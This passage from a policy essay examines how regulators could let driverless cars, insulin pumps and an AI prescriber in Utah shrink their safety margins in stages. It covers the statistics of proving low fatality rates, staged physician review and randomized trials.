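An outcome standard also lets a company use up its safety advantage. Suppose a car has 70% fewer crashes than careful drivers while keeping the same following distance as they do. The company could shorten that distance until the car had only 5% fewer crashes and still meet both aims of the British Act. Koopman and Widen call a similar case a *risk subsidy*. A maker adds automatic emergency braking, which makes the car safer, and then an automation feature that makes it less safe, but the car is still safer than the average car. To prevent this, a regulator would have to compare each new version with the previous one as well as with human drivers.

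American regulators have even less say in advance. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) explains that makers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which do not explicitly address driverless systems, and that states govern how the vehicles operate. The federal agency is updating its guidance, but GlobalAutoRegs (2026) notes that the guidance is voluntary and that comments stay open until July 2027. A company therefore doesn't need federal approval to shorten the gap its cars keep through a software update, though it may have to defend the choice afterwards if somebody sues.

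### How many miles count as proof

Someone who wants evidence before a margin shrinks has to decide how much. The arithmetic is simplest when nothing has gone wrong. If a failure has probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, 100 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%. To show with the same confidence that its death rate is below one per 100 million miles, a fleet has to drive about 300 million miles without a death. A single death raises the requirement to about 474 million miles, and two raise it to 630 million.

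A good system can easily fail this test. A system whose true rate is one death per 200 million miles, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of driving 300 million miles without a death.

Waymo had driven 271 million driverless miles by September 2026. Even with no deaths, that would establish only that its death rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles. Whether that is safer than human drivers depends on which drivers it is compared with. Koopman and Widen give one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in the United Kingdom. Waymo's mileage without a death would be enough to show that it beats the American rate, but showing that it beats the British rate would take 576 million miles. They also report that the death rate in Pennsylvania differs about fivefold between the safest and most dangerous types of road. Someone also has to decide whether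 to count a death when a speeding driver hits a driverless car.

Less serious crashes happen often enough to be compared sooner, and Waymo's record on those is much better than that of human drivers. Koopman and Widen doubt how well such crashes predict deaths. One faulty software update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdrew it, and no one could have predicted them from the earlier record.

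Software changes also weaken the evidence, because the earlier miles were driven with older software. About 101 million of Waymo's miles came after its cars became more assertive. Counting just those miles, a record with no deaths would show only that the death rate was below 3 per 100 million miles, a limit more than twice the American human rate. Ignoring all the earlier miles is too strict when an update only corrects a map. But, as with Google's cooling limits, a good record at a two-second gap is poor evidence about a one-second gap, however many miles it covers.

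Near misses provide evidence faster. The European Commission has tested possible warning signs on American recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving and time to collision scored 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Distance scores well partly because a car about to hit another is necessarily close to it. The recorded drivers were also human, and a short distance is less alarming when the car behind reacts faster than a person. A regulator who used the distance indicator unchanged would penalise a recalculated margin whether or not it was dangerous.

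### Shrinking a margin in stages

No regulator can wait for 300 million miles before every adjustment. The alternative is to make small changes, watch what happens and reverse them if something goes wrong.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for this. A maker normally needs a new review before changing a medical device in ways that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This requirement suits AI badly because developers keep retraining it. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. The maker can then make those changes without another FDA review if the tests meet the plan's requirements. Changes outside the plan may need a new review.

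Suppose an insulin pump delivers 60% of each correction it calculates, as Control-IQ does, and its maker wants to deliver 70%. A plan might allow 65% first, and 70% only if severe low blood sugar had not become more common among the first few thousand users. The FDA might refuse such a plan. Testing on stored patient records before release would reveal any general loss of accuracy, but not how people change their meals or their own doses when the pump delivers larger corrections. Monitoring users could reveal harm from those changes, but only if it were frequent enough to stand out among a few thousand people. Neither stage is designed to detect a hazard that nobody thought of when writing the plan.

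Utah is relaxing supervision of AI prescribing in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a pilot that began on 5 October, in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The table shows the chance of catching at least one error, assuming one prescription per patient, 20 prescriptions in each weekly sample and a physician who recognises every mistake.

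| Stage | If 1 in 20 prescriptions is wrong | If 1 in 1,000 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients, approval beforehand | 99% | 10% |
| Next 400 patients, review afterwards | Almost certain | 33% |
| Weekly sample of 20 | 64% each week | 2% each week |

In the first stage the physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it, but in the second she can only discover it later, perhaps after the patient has used the cream. If all 500 prescriptions are correct, the true error rate is probably below 0.6%. The weekly sample would soon reveal a large fault introduced by a later update, but an error that affects one patient in 1,000 would typically go unnoticed for about a year.

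Even a perfect reviewer sees only what the system recorded. If a patient does not mention that she is pregnant, or a photograph makes another skin disease look like acne, the physician may make the same mistake as the AI. A review of the prescription also will not catch reactions that develop weeks later. A physician who has approved 90 sound prescriptions in a row may read the next ten less carefully.

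These limits are tolerable because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Utah is reducing the supervision but keeping that margin. The same numbers would be far too small for a drug that might kill one patient in 10,000, because ruling out that risk would take about 30,000 patients without a death.

A driverless fleet could shorten its following distance in the same way, with a fairer comparison. The company would shorten the gap by a fifth of a second in a randomly chosen half of its cars and leave the rest unchanged. Choosing the cars at random would avoid the problem that frailty caused in the studies of low drug doses. At Waymo's rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, each group would need to drive about 15 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of crashes. Detecting a 20% increase would take about 270 million miles in each group,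 roughly as many as the whole fleet has ever driven.

Hard braking is more frequent, so measuring it would give a result sooner. But the trial would miss any harm to drivers several cars back, who are in neither group. A few hundred cars with shorter gaps also might not change other drivers' habits the way a whole city of them would.

### People harmed by waiting

Taking longer to prove that a system is safe can also lead to deaths. If driverless cars halve the death rate, each year of delay in replacing 10 billion miles of American human driving leads to about 68 more deaths. Koopman and Widen cite a report by Kalra and Groves (2017), which popularised the idea that companies should deploy the technology once it is 10% safer than human drivers. The British government makes a milder version of this argument, warning that a standard above "careful and competent" would delay the benefits.

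Koopman and Widen reply that nobody can measure the supposed reduction in deaths when deployment starts, so it is a prediction that may be wrong. Accepting extra deaths now in the hope of saving more people later also imposes the risk on people who may never benefit. They fear that relying on the average would eventually make the public lose trust in the industry, which could delay the technology further.

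Their dispute with Kalra and Groves is about when to put driverless cars on the road, which is a separate decision from how much following distance the cars should keep. A car can go into service with the gap a careful human driver would keep and start saving lives at once, while its maker gathers evidence for a shorter one. Waiting for that evidence then mostly harms people stuck in slower traffic. The harm could include some crashes if hesitant cars provoke other drivers, but it is much smaller than the loss of the 68 lives.

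This reply works less well in medicine, where the margin itself can injure the patient. If a 2 mm margin around the prostate controls cancer as well as a 4 mm one, every man treated with the wider margin during ten years of follow-up runs a needless risk of bladder and bowel damage. If it doesn't, cancer will return in some men whom the wider margin would have protected. A hospital can't avoid both risks by waiting, but it can assign margins at random and follow both groups, so that the results can at least guide the treatment of later patients.
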